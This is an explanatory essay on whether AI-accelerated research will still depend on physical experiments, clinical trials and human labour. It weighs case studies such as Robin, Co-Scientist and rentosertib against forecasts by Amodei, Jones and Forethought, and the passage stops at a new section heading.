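# Whether technological progress still needs human labour and physical experiments once AI accelerates research

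## What is the disagreement about?

Research involves both thinking and practical work. Scientists read, form hypotheses, plan tests and interpret results, while someone grows the cells, builds the apparatus or enrols the patients. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have become good at a large part of the thinking. Economists, AI researchers and forecasters disagree about whether technological progress will continue to depend on physical experiments and human labour, or whether advanced AI will eventually make human work nearly redundant.

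AI can help choose which drugs to test, but the tests still require physical work. *Conjecture Machines* (2026), a Google DeepMind essay based on interviews with the company's own researchers, describes a search for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver. Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two drugs based on his own reading and decades of experience, and Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind AI system, picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and also promoted regrowth. Five drugs is a very small sample, and Google DeepMind has an interest in the result. But somebody still had to obtain all five drugs, keep liver cells alive and measure the effects. Results in cells may not hold in patients, so a treatment is still several rounds of testing away, if it comes at all.

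*Cognitive labour* is work that can be done entirely by thinking, writing, calculating or coding. *Real-world labour* is work that acts on physical things, such as running experiments, building equipment, manufacturing and construction, whether people or machines do it. *Validation* means testing whether an idea holds, by proof, computation or physical experiment.

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is a less settled term. Roughly, it means AI that can do the work people can do at a competitive cost, but authors differ on whether this includes physical work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, requires performance at the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of *non-physical* tasks. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo defines AGI as computers being able to do all economically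 valuable work, including physical work through the machines they control. He requires only that this be feasible with enough computing power, even if it is expensive. The forecasting site Metaculus includes robotics tests in its main AGI question. So two people who both expect AGI in five years may still disagree about whether there will be capable robots by then.

### Three claims that people run together

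Someone who insists that science will always need the laboratory could have any of these in mind:

1. Progress needs physical experiments and physical production.
2. People must carry out those experiments and that production.
3. People must direct the research and check its results.

A project can automate some of the human labour in research and still need physical experiments. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of cooperating AI programs, also called Robin, that searched for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers, proposed ten mechanisms behind the disease and chose a laboratory test of how well certain retinal cells swallow debris. It then reviewed about 400 more papers and ranked 30 existing drugs to try. People tested five of them. Robin analysed the data and suggested a follow-up experiment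 and more drugs, ten of which people tested. The best performer was ripasudil, which is already used in Japan to treat glaucoma.

Every experiment in that project was physical, and people carried out all of them. Robin and people shared the direction of the work. Robin chose the hypotheses and the type of test, but people chose the disease, decided which drugs to take from the ranked list, and replaced the material the cells were meant to take in with fluorescent beads, because beads were available. The results also needed checking. Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased the cells' uptake 7.5-fold, while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. Both found an increase, but anyone deciding whether to pay for a clinical trial would want to know which figure is right.

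In future, some of the three claims could be true while others are false. If robots took over the bench work, progress would still need experiments but would no longer need people to run them. Physical limits could also constrain progress even if no human workers were needed. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out in *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's paper, that scarce materials such as rare earth minerals might limit growth regardless of AGI. And people might keep choosing the questions long after they stop doing laboratory work. The economist Charles Jones stresses this last possibility in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), observing that computers invert matrices very quickly but humans still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

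### What "necessary" can mean

The word "need" causes as much trouble as the claims themselves. An input can be *indispensable*, so that nothing happens without it. It can be *pace-setting*, so that the supply or speed of that input governs how fast the whole thing goes; economists call such an input a bottleneck or a "weak link". Or it can be merely *helpful*: more of it improves the result, but progress continues without it. (Restrepo builds his model on a formal version of this last contrast, between "bottleneck" work and "supplementary" work that growth can do without.)

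A computer needs electricity to check a mathematical proof, but nobody thinks the power supply limits how fast mathematics advances. Human readers of proofs are in roughly the reverse position. If an AI system writes its proof in Lean, a formal language that a computer can verify line by line, no human needs to read the proof for it to be correct. Yet Thang Luong, who led Google DeepMind's work on a proof-writing system called Aletheia, warns of "proof indigestion", with AI producing results faster than mathematicians can review them. If mathematicians insist on understanding a result before they build on it, their reading limits how fast mathematics advances.

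Some steps in research take just as long when a robot does them, because cell lines need time to grow and chemical reactions need time to finish. Google DeepMind concludes that laboratory work sets the pace for much of science. How much these delays matter depends on where they occur. The philosopher Toby Ord has studied feedback loops in which better AI produces still better AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can't approach infinity at a finite date unless the time needed to go once round the loop rapidly approaches zero. A physical step with a fixed minimum duration inside the loop would therefore rule out that kind of growth, though growth could still be very fast.

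### From an idea to a technology in use

An idea passes through six stages before it becomes a technology that people use: hypothesis, design, experiment, measurement, scale-up and deployment. The work at each stage varies greatly by subject.

| Stage | Mathematical theorem | New drug | Fusion power plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A statement that might be true | A protein to target and a molecule that might act on it | A way to confine hot fuel and get useful energy out |
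| Design | A strategy for the proof | Compounds to make, plans for trials | Magnets or lasers, vessel, fuel supply |
| Experiment | Working out the proof | Tests in cells, animals and then patients | Building a machine and running it |
| Measurement | Checking each step | Benefits and side effects over weeks or years | Energy output, wear on the machine |
| Scale-up | Almost nothing | Manufacturing to a consistent standard | A full-size plant and its suppliers |
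| Deployment | Use in other proofs or in software | Approval, distribution, prescribing | Licensing, grid connection, maintenance |

The theorem is the most favourable case for AI, because a computer can handle everything down to the measurement row. In February 2026 mathematicians ran a contest called First Proof, with ten research problems they had kept unpublished so that no AI system could have trained on the answers. Aletheia solved six within the week allowed. Proving a theorem requires no physical experiments, though the computer's chips have to be manufactured. People might still choose the questions and understand the answers, which is roughly the work that Alex Davies, another Google DeepMind researcher, imagines being left for mathematicians.

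Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine built one AI system to find proteins that cause disease and another to design molecules that bind to them. In Business Standard's *An AI-generated lung medicine may also 'cure' ageing, trial shows*, the company's founder likened designing the molecules to scanning a lock and generating a key. The company says in *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (2026) that it took about 18 months to get from choosing the protein to having a candidate ready for preclinical testing.

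Then came the patients. In a 12-week trial with 71 of them, those on the highest daily dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity while those on placebo lost 20.3, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. That was encouraging but small and short, so in September 2026 the company began a Phase III trial, the large test that regulators want before approval. It aims to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres and treat them for 52 weeks. The lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects three to four years from the start of Phase III to approval "under favorable conditions", as Insilico Medicine (2026) reported when announcing the first dose. Suppose a better AI had cut the 18 months at the front to a single afternoon. The three to four years at the back would still be there. (A better AI might also choose drugs that fail less often, which would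 save a great deal of time across many projects, but it wouldn't shorten this trial.)

A fusion plant would generate power by joining light atomic nuclei, and nobody has yet built one that supplies a grid. Thinking can do a lot here too, since engineers simulate the hot fuel and the magnets before they build anything. But workers or robots still have to make the parts of an enormous machine, assemble them, and run it long enough to learn how its inner walls stand up to years of bombardment by neutrons. The drug's slowest stages consist largely of waiting for human bodies to respond. A fusion plant also requires waiting, but some of the delay comes from construction, which more workers or robots could plausibly speed up.

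### The first years and the later decades

*Long-horizon progress* means advances that would take decades of cumulative work at today's pace. In the most ambitious version of the question, from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, everything you would expect to be invented and discovered by 2125 arrives within ten years. The paper counts scientific breakthroughs and "other intellectual advances" as progress, along with new machines. If progress is an average over all fields, fast advances in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields could add up to a century's worth in a decade even if medicine stood still, though someone waiting for a lung drug or a fusion plant would hardly call that a century of progress.

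The answer may also change with time, partly because robots have to be built first. The Forethought paper predicts that when experiments become the bottleneck, people will at first move into running more of them, perhaps under AI management, and robots will take over later. On that view, experiments would need human labour in the first years after AGI but no longer need it some decades later. Fixed delays have a similar effect. At the speed Xu describes, a drug that entered Phase III on the day AGI arrived would reach the market in the third or fourth year, so even if AI could do a lot for medicine, little of that would be visible in the early years.

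AI researchers seem to make a similar distinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey on whether explosive technological progress would follow once machines reach human level. Respondents typically gave it a 20% chance within two years of that point and an 80% chance within thirty, and these figures had barely changed since 2016. The estimates are opinions about a hypothetical and predate the current generation of AI systems.

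The same survey asked about an *intelligence explosion*, which properly means a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI improving AI. The survey defined it more broadly, as AI doing nearly all research and development and technological progress in general becoming more than ten times faster within five years. That definition goes beyond AI getting better at AI research, much of which is coding, to all of technology speeding up, and this second step is in dispute here. Even the narrower claim is uncertain. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers about it, and *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus on whether automating AI research would make progress accelerate or level off.

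### The two poles

People at one extreme expect human work to become nearly redundant to progress. Their argument starts from the growth of AI's cognitive labour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that, if current trends hold, total AI research effort will be growing at least 25-fold a year when it matches that of human researchers, whose numbers grow by about 4% a year. The paper accepts that physical experiments and equipment will slow progress, but still judges a century of progress in a decade more likely than not. It argues that so much thinking would make each experiment far more useful, that simulation would replace some experiments, and that robots would in time take over the manual work. It further argues that robots would build ever more factories and robots. Restrepo reaches a similar conclusion through economic theory. In his model, machines eventually do all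 the work that growth depends on. People may still keep plenty of jobs because, as Fortune (2026) summarised it, most human work isn't important enough to bother automating. Neither source denies that physical work must be done, but both deny that humans must do it.

Others expect whatever AI can't yet do to hold back progress. Jones accepts that AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, and thinks it quite possible that growth will accelerate. But he notes that people today have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s and are not 100 million times more productive. In slides for a talk at Stanford (2026), he estimates that infinite software would make the United States only about 2% richer, since software is about 2% of its economy and everything else would still be scarce. He expects large gains only once machines have taken over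 the vast majority of the weak links, the tasks that limit output. In the meantime, he expects modest effects on growth for at least a decade or two, according to the blog Conversable Economist (2026). In a simulation he built with Christopher Tonetti, growth can eventually become explosive, but only after 75 years, according to a summary from Princeton. Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that they do so largely because economists treat weak links as serious constraints on growth and AI optimists don't.

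## Can reasoning and simulation replace physical experiments?

People were arguing about this long before AI could do any research, and two essays from 2008 still mark out the opposing positions.

In *Thinkism*, on his site The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that a sufficiently intelligent machine could solve problems just by thinking about them. He was answering people who expected a "Singularity", in which smarter-than-human AI rapidly solves every technical problem. In one scenario he quotes, such an AI works out in a few hours how to design artificial proteins, emails orders to several laboratories, and two days later has the ingredients of a nanotechnology device. Kelly expects "not much" to happen the day after such an AI appears. He argues that nobody could discover why cells age by reading everything ever published, because most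 of the necessary measurements don't exist yet, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and that even fast simulations must be checked against real systems, which can't be sped up in the same way.

Kelly's argument works well against the claim that everything will change overnight, but much less well as a reason to "relax", as he tells his readers to do. He grants that AI could speed up science, perhaps significantly, and his argument is as compatible with a twentyfold acceleration as with a doubling. He also assumes that there is little left to discover from existing knowledge, but the history of CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, suggests otherwise. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system that CRISPR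 is based on. It took them another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes, as Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, points out in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A cleverer reader could probably have saved some of those years, though it's hard to know how many, because some of them went on necessary experiments.

By contrast, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), that a good enough reasoner needs very little data. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker, transmitting one bit of information per second. They stop after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits. Scientists work out that the bits form a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and start to guess at the physics there. Another picture arrives every ten years. By the third picture, the scientists have most of the laws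 of motion. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a minute fraction of the information available to him. He claims that an ideal reasoner who saw three video frames of a falling apple would have Einstein's theory of gravity on its list of possibilities.

The mathematics behind this is sound. One bit of evidence can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. Picking one hypothesis out of a million equally likely ones therefore takes at least 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is about a million. Three letters of ordinary computer text take up 24 bits, and scientists usually have far more data than that.

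Most of the available data is irrelevant to any given research question. Yudkowsky himself mentions that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. All the photographs ever taken of a patient, for example, contain almost no information about whether an untested molecule will damage her liver. To find out, someone has to expose liver tissue, or something that behaves enough like it, to the molecule.

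His own story illustrates the problem. After the first picture, two theories survive ten years of analysis by the best minds on Earth. The first 128 bits of the second picture, which take about two minutes to arrive, rule out one of them. The humans eventually outwit the aliens, partly by reading the aliens' physics papers and partly by paying an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials. They therefore still depend on laboratory work, which the aliens do for them.

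Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner also has unlimited computing power, which no real AI has. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, tested how well current models learn from experiments. The test used five simulated worlds, each with about five invented rules unlike Earth's, so that textbook knowledge wouldn't help. An AI system could experiment in each world for up to 24 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Neither found more than three in the ecology, physics or genetics world. The scoring was generous, since ARIA counted the best of three attempts and didn't penalise wrong rules. Scores had risen a lot in six months, so these limits may not last. But the systems missed many rules even though their experiments were easier to run than real ones, with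 instruments that responded immediately and cells that never needed feeding.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Neither 2008 essay gives a way to estimate how much faster research could go, but Amodei tries to. He imagines "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He then borrows the economists' idea of a marginal return, the extra output from a bit more of one input. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring pilots. Applying this idea to intelligence, Amodei asks how much being smarter helps with a particular task, over what period, and what runs short once intelligence is plentiful.

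He lists five things that might limit how much AI can speed up research. Physical processes are slow, because cells and animals grow at their own speed and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are plenty of theories but too few collider results to choose between them. Some systems are intrinsically unpredictable. If a small error in a forecast doubles every day, making the starting measurements a thousand times more accurate extends the useful forecast by only about ten days. Humans impose constraints through trial regulations, habits and governments, and the laws of physics set limits that can't be broken.

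Amodei expects most of these limits to be strict at first and to loosen later. For example, AI might develop experiments on cells that replace experiments on animals, or help build a bigger particle collider.

He forecasts that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He thinks a small number of big discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools or techniques, such as CRISPR, new kinds of microscope and genome sequencing. He believes better researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He points out that the same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters. Many could also have been made years earlier, and many came from small projects that nobody expected much of.

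This is suggestive but far from proof, because people who make one big discovery often get better laboratories and better students, which would help them make another even if they were no cleverer than their rivals. Amodei calls the tenfold figure a guess. He is "very skeptical" of a century of progress in one year because experiments have a minimum duration and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

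Some commenters on the forum LessWrong thought Amodei's essay too cautious, complaining that he seems to imagine AI staying only slightly smarter than the best humans for years. One doubted that anyone could be confident there are no ways round his bottlenecks, given how much more thought AI could put into looking for them. That's a fair reason to be uncertain about how long the delays will be, but it doesn't identify any particular shortcut.

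### How different fields check their answers

How far thinking can go depends a great deal on how a field finds out whether an idea is right.

Checking a mathematical proof is cognitive work, so AI can both discover results and validate them. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Many came with Lean proofs, which a computer can check. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, so those remain unverified until someone formalises them or reads them carefully. Even with a Lean proof, a mathematician may want to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper's title. But mathematics doesn't have to wait for laboratory experiments, so its progress could keep accelerating for as long as computers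 keep getting faster.

Engineers can replace some physical experiments with simulations. They can test thousands of wing shapes on a computer because they know the equations for airflow and have measured the properties of air and aluminium. A simulation works out the consequences of what its builders already know or assume, so it's much less useful when they lack the relevant measurements, as with the inner wall of a fusion plant after ten years of neutron bombardment. Engineers still fly a prototype before an aircraft carries passengers, partly because simulations contain approximations and their builders may have left something out.

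Biology is harder still, and people often cite AlphaFold as evidence that AI can overcome the difficulty. AlphaFold is a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. It has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, as NDTV Profit notes in *Cancer, Alzheimer's To Be Cured In 10 Years?*, while working out a single structure in the laboratory could take months or years. For those proteins, a prediction often replaces an experiment.

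But AlphaFold learned from experiments. It was trained on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971, to which laboratories around the world had contributed roughly 170,000 structures by the time of training. Researchers had spent decades trying to calculate protein shapes from physics, which is closer to what Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner would do, and AlphaFold did much better. Its success came from an unusually large, clean and relevant set of measurements and a very good way of learning from them. Few other parts of biology have an archive like it.

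"Virtual cells" are AI models meant to simulate whole cells. They typically take a cell's pattern of gene activity, plus a proposed change such as switching off a gene, and predict the gene activity afterwards. In a 2025 *Nature Methods* paper, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested several leading models on human cells in which experimenters had altered two genes at once. None of the models beat a very crude method that added together the effects of altering each gene separately. The models also didn't consistently beat simple methods at predicting the effect of altering a gene they hadn't seen altered before.

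Later models may well do better, particularly as laboratories produce more data of this kind. But even a model that predicted gene activity perfectly, though it could help a researcher choose which of a thousand experiments to run first, wouldn't predict how an organ responds to a drug over a year, let alone whether the patient feels better.

### Rounds and delays

Suppose a team developing a treatment needs twenty successive rounds of research, each with three months of thinking and three months of experiments, followed by a single three-year trial in patients. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is common.

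| | Research rounds | Final trial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do the thinking | 20 × 6 months = 10 years | 3 years | 13 years |
| Thinking is instant | 20 × 3 months = 5 years | 3 years | 8 years |
| Thinking is instant and half the rounds are enough | 10 × 3 months = 2.5 years | 3 years | 5.5 years |

Infinitely fast thinking would save five of the project's thirteen years. If the AI also reasoned better, choosing its experiments well enough to need fewer of them, it would save another two and a half. Even an AI that needed no experiments before the trial would still take three years, so this project can't go more than 4.3 times faster unless the trial changes too.

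A tenfold acceleration could come from running more projects at once. If teams start ten times as many projects a year, and each takes 5.5 years, then after that delay ten times as many treatments arrive every year. The teams would also have ten times as many trials under way at any moment and need about ten times as many patients. Amodei means something like this by "massive parallelism".

Compressing a century of research into a decade only works if the projects don't depend on each other. A century has room for between seven and eight consecutive 13-year projects. If each needed the results of the last, the same sequence would still take about 42 years at 5.5 years per project. Amodei thinks that many major discoveries, perhaps most, are independent of one another, and cites his general experience as a biologist. His forecast depends heavily on that judgement. Someone who thinks that curing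 Alzheimer's requires four discoveries, each dependent on the one before, should expect a cure much later than he does.

### What clinical trials allow

The three-year trial in the example is optimistic. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), by the American biotechnology trade association BIO and two data firms, measured how long drugs spent at each stage. On average, Phase I, which mainly tests safety, took 2.3 years. Phase II, the first serious test of whether a drug works, took 3.6 years, and the large Phase III trials took 3.3. Regulatory review took another 1.3, for a total of 10.5 years from the first human trial to approval, not counting the time spent finding the drug.

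In a video for investors before Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, Amodei said of cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness that "these will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", as reported in Financial Express' *'Cancer, Alzheimer's will be relics of the past'*. At the average pace BIO reports, a drug that entered its first human trial that month would win approval in 2037, shortly after that decade ends.

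The date has changed little since Amodei's 2024 essay, which said that, if powerful AI came soon, its medical advances might arrive in 7 to 12 years, or between 2031 and 2036. But in the essay he counted those years only from when powerful AI existed, and he allowed that some rare cancers would probably persist and that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse. The sentence that made the headlines omits those qualifications. He was more careful after the listing, repeating that AI could compress a century of progress into a decade but adding that "experiments and clinical trials will still take time", according to Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?*. Anthropic has also bought several biotech startups and reportedly opened a laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area, as Kalinic (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of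 Miracles'*, so the company evidently still expects to need physical experiments.

Dave Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, called the prediction unlikely to come true and said that "randomized human proof is the long pole in the tent", meaning that trials in patients are the slowest part. Jeff Leiden of Vertex Pharmaceuticals had already dismissed another technology leader's claim that AI would cure 90% of disease in seven years as "complete BS", according to Mint's *Silicon Valley promises AI will cure disease. Drugmaker CEOs aren't buying It*. Kalinic reports that Vertex had tried about 50 AI companies on some 10,000 compounds, and none had produced a working drug on its own. The drug executives and the technology leaders all have commercial interests at stake. Leiden's evidence covers only how well AI has designed drugs so far, and better AI could quickly make it obsolete. Ricks's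 point would hold even if AI designed drugs perfectly, because someone would still have to show that the drugs worked.

Less of that time is fixed than the averages suggest. Patients in the Phase III trial of rentosertib, the AI-designed lung drug, take it for 52 weeks, but approval is expected to take three to four years. Much of the remaining time is spent recruiting patients, collecting and analysing results, and waiting for regulators. AI could help with all of these if hospitals and regulators allow it.

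More effective drugs would also be quicker to test. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect a benefit. He is right that weaker effects require larger trials. The number of patients needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. COVID-19 vaccines were approved in nine months, and he thinks about a year from start to finish could become normal for drugs that work really well.

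Quick clinical trials seem plausible for a vaccine during a pandemic, when enough people in the comparison group catch the disease within a few months to show whether the vaccine works. They're much less plausible for a drug to prevent Alzheimer's. A trial can't show that the drug works until enough people who aren't taking it have developed the disease, and designing a better drug doesn't make that happen sooner. A trial also has to follow people for at least five years to detect rare side effects that take five years to appear.

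Researchers could avoid some of the waiting with an early indicator, such as a blood test that reliably shows years in advance who will get the disease. But someone first has to check the indicator against the outcome itself, which means waiting at least once. Skipping that check can kill patients. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign, until a large trial found that two of the drugs increased deaths. Amodei thinks a trustworthy indicator of ageing may be what lifespan research needs most. He also admits that AI might double the human lifespan within a decade without anyone being able to tell by then.

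Intelligence can help more before the trial. A better instrument might shorten each round of research from three months to one, so ten rounds would take ten months instead of 30. Teams can also test every possibility at once instead of waiting for one result before starting the next experiment. If there are ten options at each of two steps, going one step at a time takes two rounds and 20 experiments, while testing all the combinations together takes one round and 100 experiments. Testing every combination takes 1,000 experiments with three steps and a million with six. An AI could plan the 1,000 experiments in an afternoon, but the team would need a laboratory big enough to run them.

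## What happens today when AI produces ideas faster than laboratories can test them?

Some scientists already have more ideas than they can test. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, combined three sources of data to find out how AI is changing research. They are based mainly at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They surveyed 637 working scientists in the United States and Britain, catalogued about 2,690 specialised scientific AI models such as AlphaFold, and analysed a sample of 15 million conversations with Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI. (Most of those conversations had nothing to do with science. According to Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the study, only about 360,000 looked like real research.)

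Hall (2026) reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of the scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that nearly a quarter named physical experiments and data collection as their main constraint today. That was the most common answer, though about three quarters named something else.

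Roughly three quarters of the scientists said AI saved them time, nearly seven hours a week on average. Of those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it checking the AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. A scientist who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking still gains more than five. According to Sina, they also put about a fifth of the saved time into experiments and data collection, which is roughly 1.4 hours a week. Researchers in many fields already spent nearly eight hours a week on that work, so AI may be easing the laboratory bottleneck a little by freeing researchers from other tasks.

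These figures are all self-reported. The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which Hall notes may have over-represented frequent AI users. The survey can't show that AI caused the backlogs. Laboratories that lose staff to budget cuts could have growing backlogs too, and in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the biologist Blekhman mentions severe cuts to American medical research budgets. The study also didn't measure the quality of the untested hypotheses, and a backlog of bad ideas wouldn't hold science back. Mihai Codreanu told Gamble that he suspects many of the hypotheses are worth considering.

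A scientist with a long queue of untested ideas has good reason to pick the ones that are easiest to test. Nearly half of the scientists surveyed said AI encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work, though most also said it had broadened their research agendas. If that's right, slow testing affects which discoveries people attempt as well as how many they make.

Drug companies also seem to find AI more useful for paperwork and analysis than for laboratory work. In spring 2026 the Pistoia Alliance, a non-profit association of life-science organisations, asked 300 industry leaders where they saw AI delivering value. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* reports that 54% said regulatory submissions and reporting, 21% research analysis, 13% automating workflows and experiments, and 1% the wet lab, where people handle chemicals and living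 material. These figures add up to 89%, which suggests that each leader chose a single area. If so, the 1% includes only those who put the wet lab first, and others may also see value there. Some of the 13% who chose automation presumably had laboratories in mind too.

### Cheap ideas and expensive tests

The philosopher Karl Popper held that science advances when people propose bold conjectures and then try to refute them. In *Conjecture Machines* (July 2026), Google DeepMind argues that AI has made conjectures abundant and cheap, while refutations remain "physical and institutional", and therefore slow and costly. Many scientists already struggle to get enough time in the facilities they need, and more ideas to test will make the queues longer.

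*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes how AI systems have made headway on mathematical problems that had been open for decades by generating and scoring huge numbers of candidate solutions. This is possible because the candidates are easy to check. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, so a laboratory using the same approach would soon run out of money.

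Google DeepMind has a stake in this argument. Engadget's *Google debuts AI-powered tools to optimize scientific research workflows* (2026) notes that Google offers its science tools to businesses through its cloud service. Google DeepMind has also set up a wet lab inside the Francis Crick Institute in London and is investing in automated laboratories. It wants governments to spend more on testing facilities, which would make its idea-generating tools more valuable. But a company that only wanted to promote those tools would be unlikely to stress that they don't speed up the slowest part of research. People outside the AI companies have reached the same conclusion, including in Imperial College London's *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*.

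Much of the delay is institutional. Blekhman points out that a research grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, if it is awarded at all. Committees take many months to approve work on people or animals, and university lawyers take months to agree on sharing data. Administrative changes can't shorten the time mice need to breed and age, but a funder could decide to award grants in four weeks. He thinks this would save more time than an AI that analysed data ten times faster.

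More ideas can also help a laboratory that can't run more tests, provided the AI is good at choosing between them. Suppose a laboratory runs ten tests a month and one idea in twenty works, so it averages one success every two months. Ten times as many ideas of the same quality wouldn't change that rate if the laboratory picked among them at random. But if an AI could rank the ideas well enough that one in five of those tested worked, the laboratory would average two successes a month, four times as many as before.

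### Robin and Co-Scientist

In 2026 *Nature* published papers on Robin and Co-Scientist. Both papers report real experiments, so they offer some evidence on how well AI chooses.

| Project | What the AI did | What people did | What the experiments found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin: dry macular degeneration | Chose a mechanism and a type of test, ranked drugs, analysed the results | Chose the disease, decided which ranked drugs to test, changed the materials, ran every experiment | Ripasudil made retinal cells take in more debris-like beads |
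| Co-Scientist: acute myeloid leukaemia | Proposed existing drugs as new treatments | Reviewed the proposals, chose which to test, ran the tests | Laboratory tests supported the predictions |
| Co-Scientist: liver fibrosis | Picked three drugs | Posed the problem, picked two other drugs, tested all five | Two of the AI's picks blocked scarring in liver cells; neither human pick helped |
| Co-Scientist: antibiotic resistance | Ranked five explanations in two days | Posed the problem, having already worked out the answer themselves | The AI's top explanation matched the existing, unpublished result |

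People did a lot of the selection in these projects. Google Cloud's *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with AI* (2026) reports that in the leukaemia work, cancer specialists reviewed Co-Scientist's proposals and chose which ones to test. Good results therefore reflect the specialists' judgement as well as the quality of the AI's proposals, and nobody knows how the rejected proposals would have performed.

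Robin's ranking has a similar gap. A reader who commented on Blekhman's essay points out that the team judged the ranking by whether it was consistent and whether experts agreed with it, not by whether highly ranked drugs work more often. As a cheap check, the reader suggests testing two or three low-ranked drugs alongside the top ones and comparing the success rates. The reader also notes that Robin's plan specified retinal cells taken directly from tissue, but the laboratory used a standard cell line because it was quicker and easier to get.

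The liver project did compare AI choices with human ones, but it was tiny. Suppose two of the five drugs were going to work no matter who had picked them. The chance that both would be among Co-Scientist's three is 3 in 10, so luck could easily explain why its picks did better than Gary Peltz's. One of its picks was vorinostat, an approved cancer treatment. Tech Times' *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (2026) reports that vorinostat reduced by 91% the changes in DNA packaging that a scarring signal causes. That's a large effect, but it was measured only in small lumps of lab-grown liver tissue.

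The most striking case, on antibiotic resistance, involved no new experiments. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads resistance. They found that some of them take tails from viruses and use them to get into new host species. Within two days, Co-Scientist ranked the same explanation first of five, and Google confirmed that it hadn't seen the unpublished work. Penadés reckoned that having the idea at the start would have saved his team years, but they would still have needed experiments to show that it was right and the other four were wrong.

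Confirmed successes like these are still rare. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the list of experimentally confirmed AI discoveries as short.

Another Co-Scientist user's experience shows how much depends on what a laboratory can afford. Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026), drawing on a report in *Nature*, describes how Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, used Co-Scientist to look for new ways to attack MYC, a protein whose activity is out of control in most cancers. The system first mistook certain clusters of proteins for the drug when they were the target, and she and a colleague spent nearly an hour correcting it. Overnight it read more than 700 papers, produced 108 strategies and rejected all but one. The remaining strategy was to glue the clusters together until the cell could no longer read the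 DNA. Her colleague said they had never thought of anything like this. A company co-founded by Pertl's own supervisor was trying to do the opposite.

A few weeks later Pertl repeated the request but specified the deadlines and budget of a PhD. Co-Scientist returned no viable hypotheses.

### The dispute over Anthropic's enzymes

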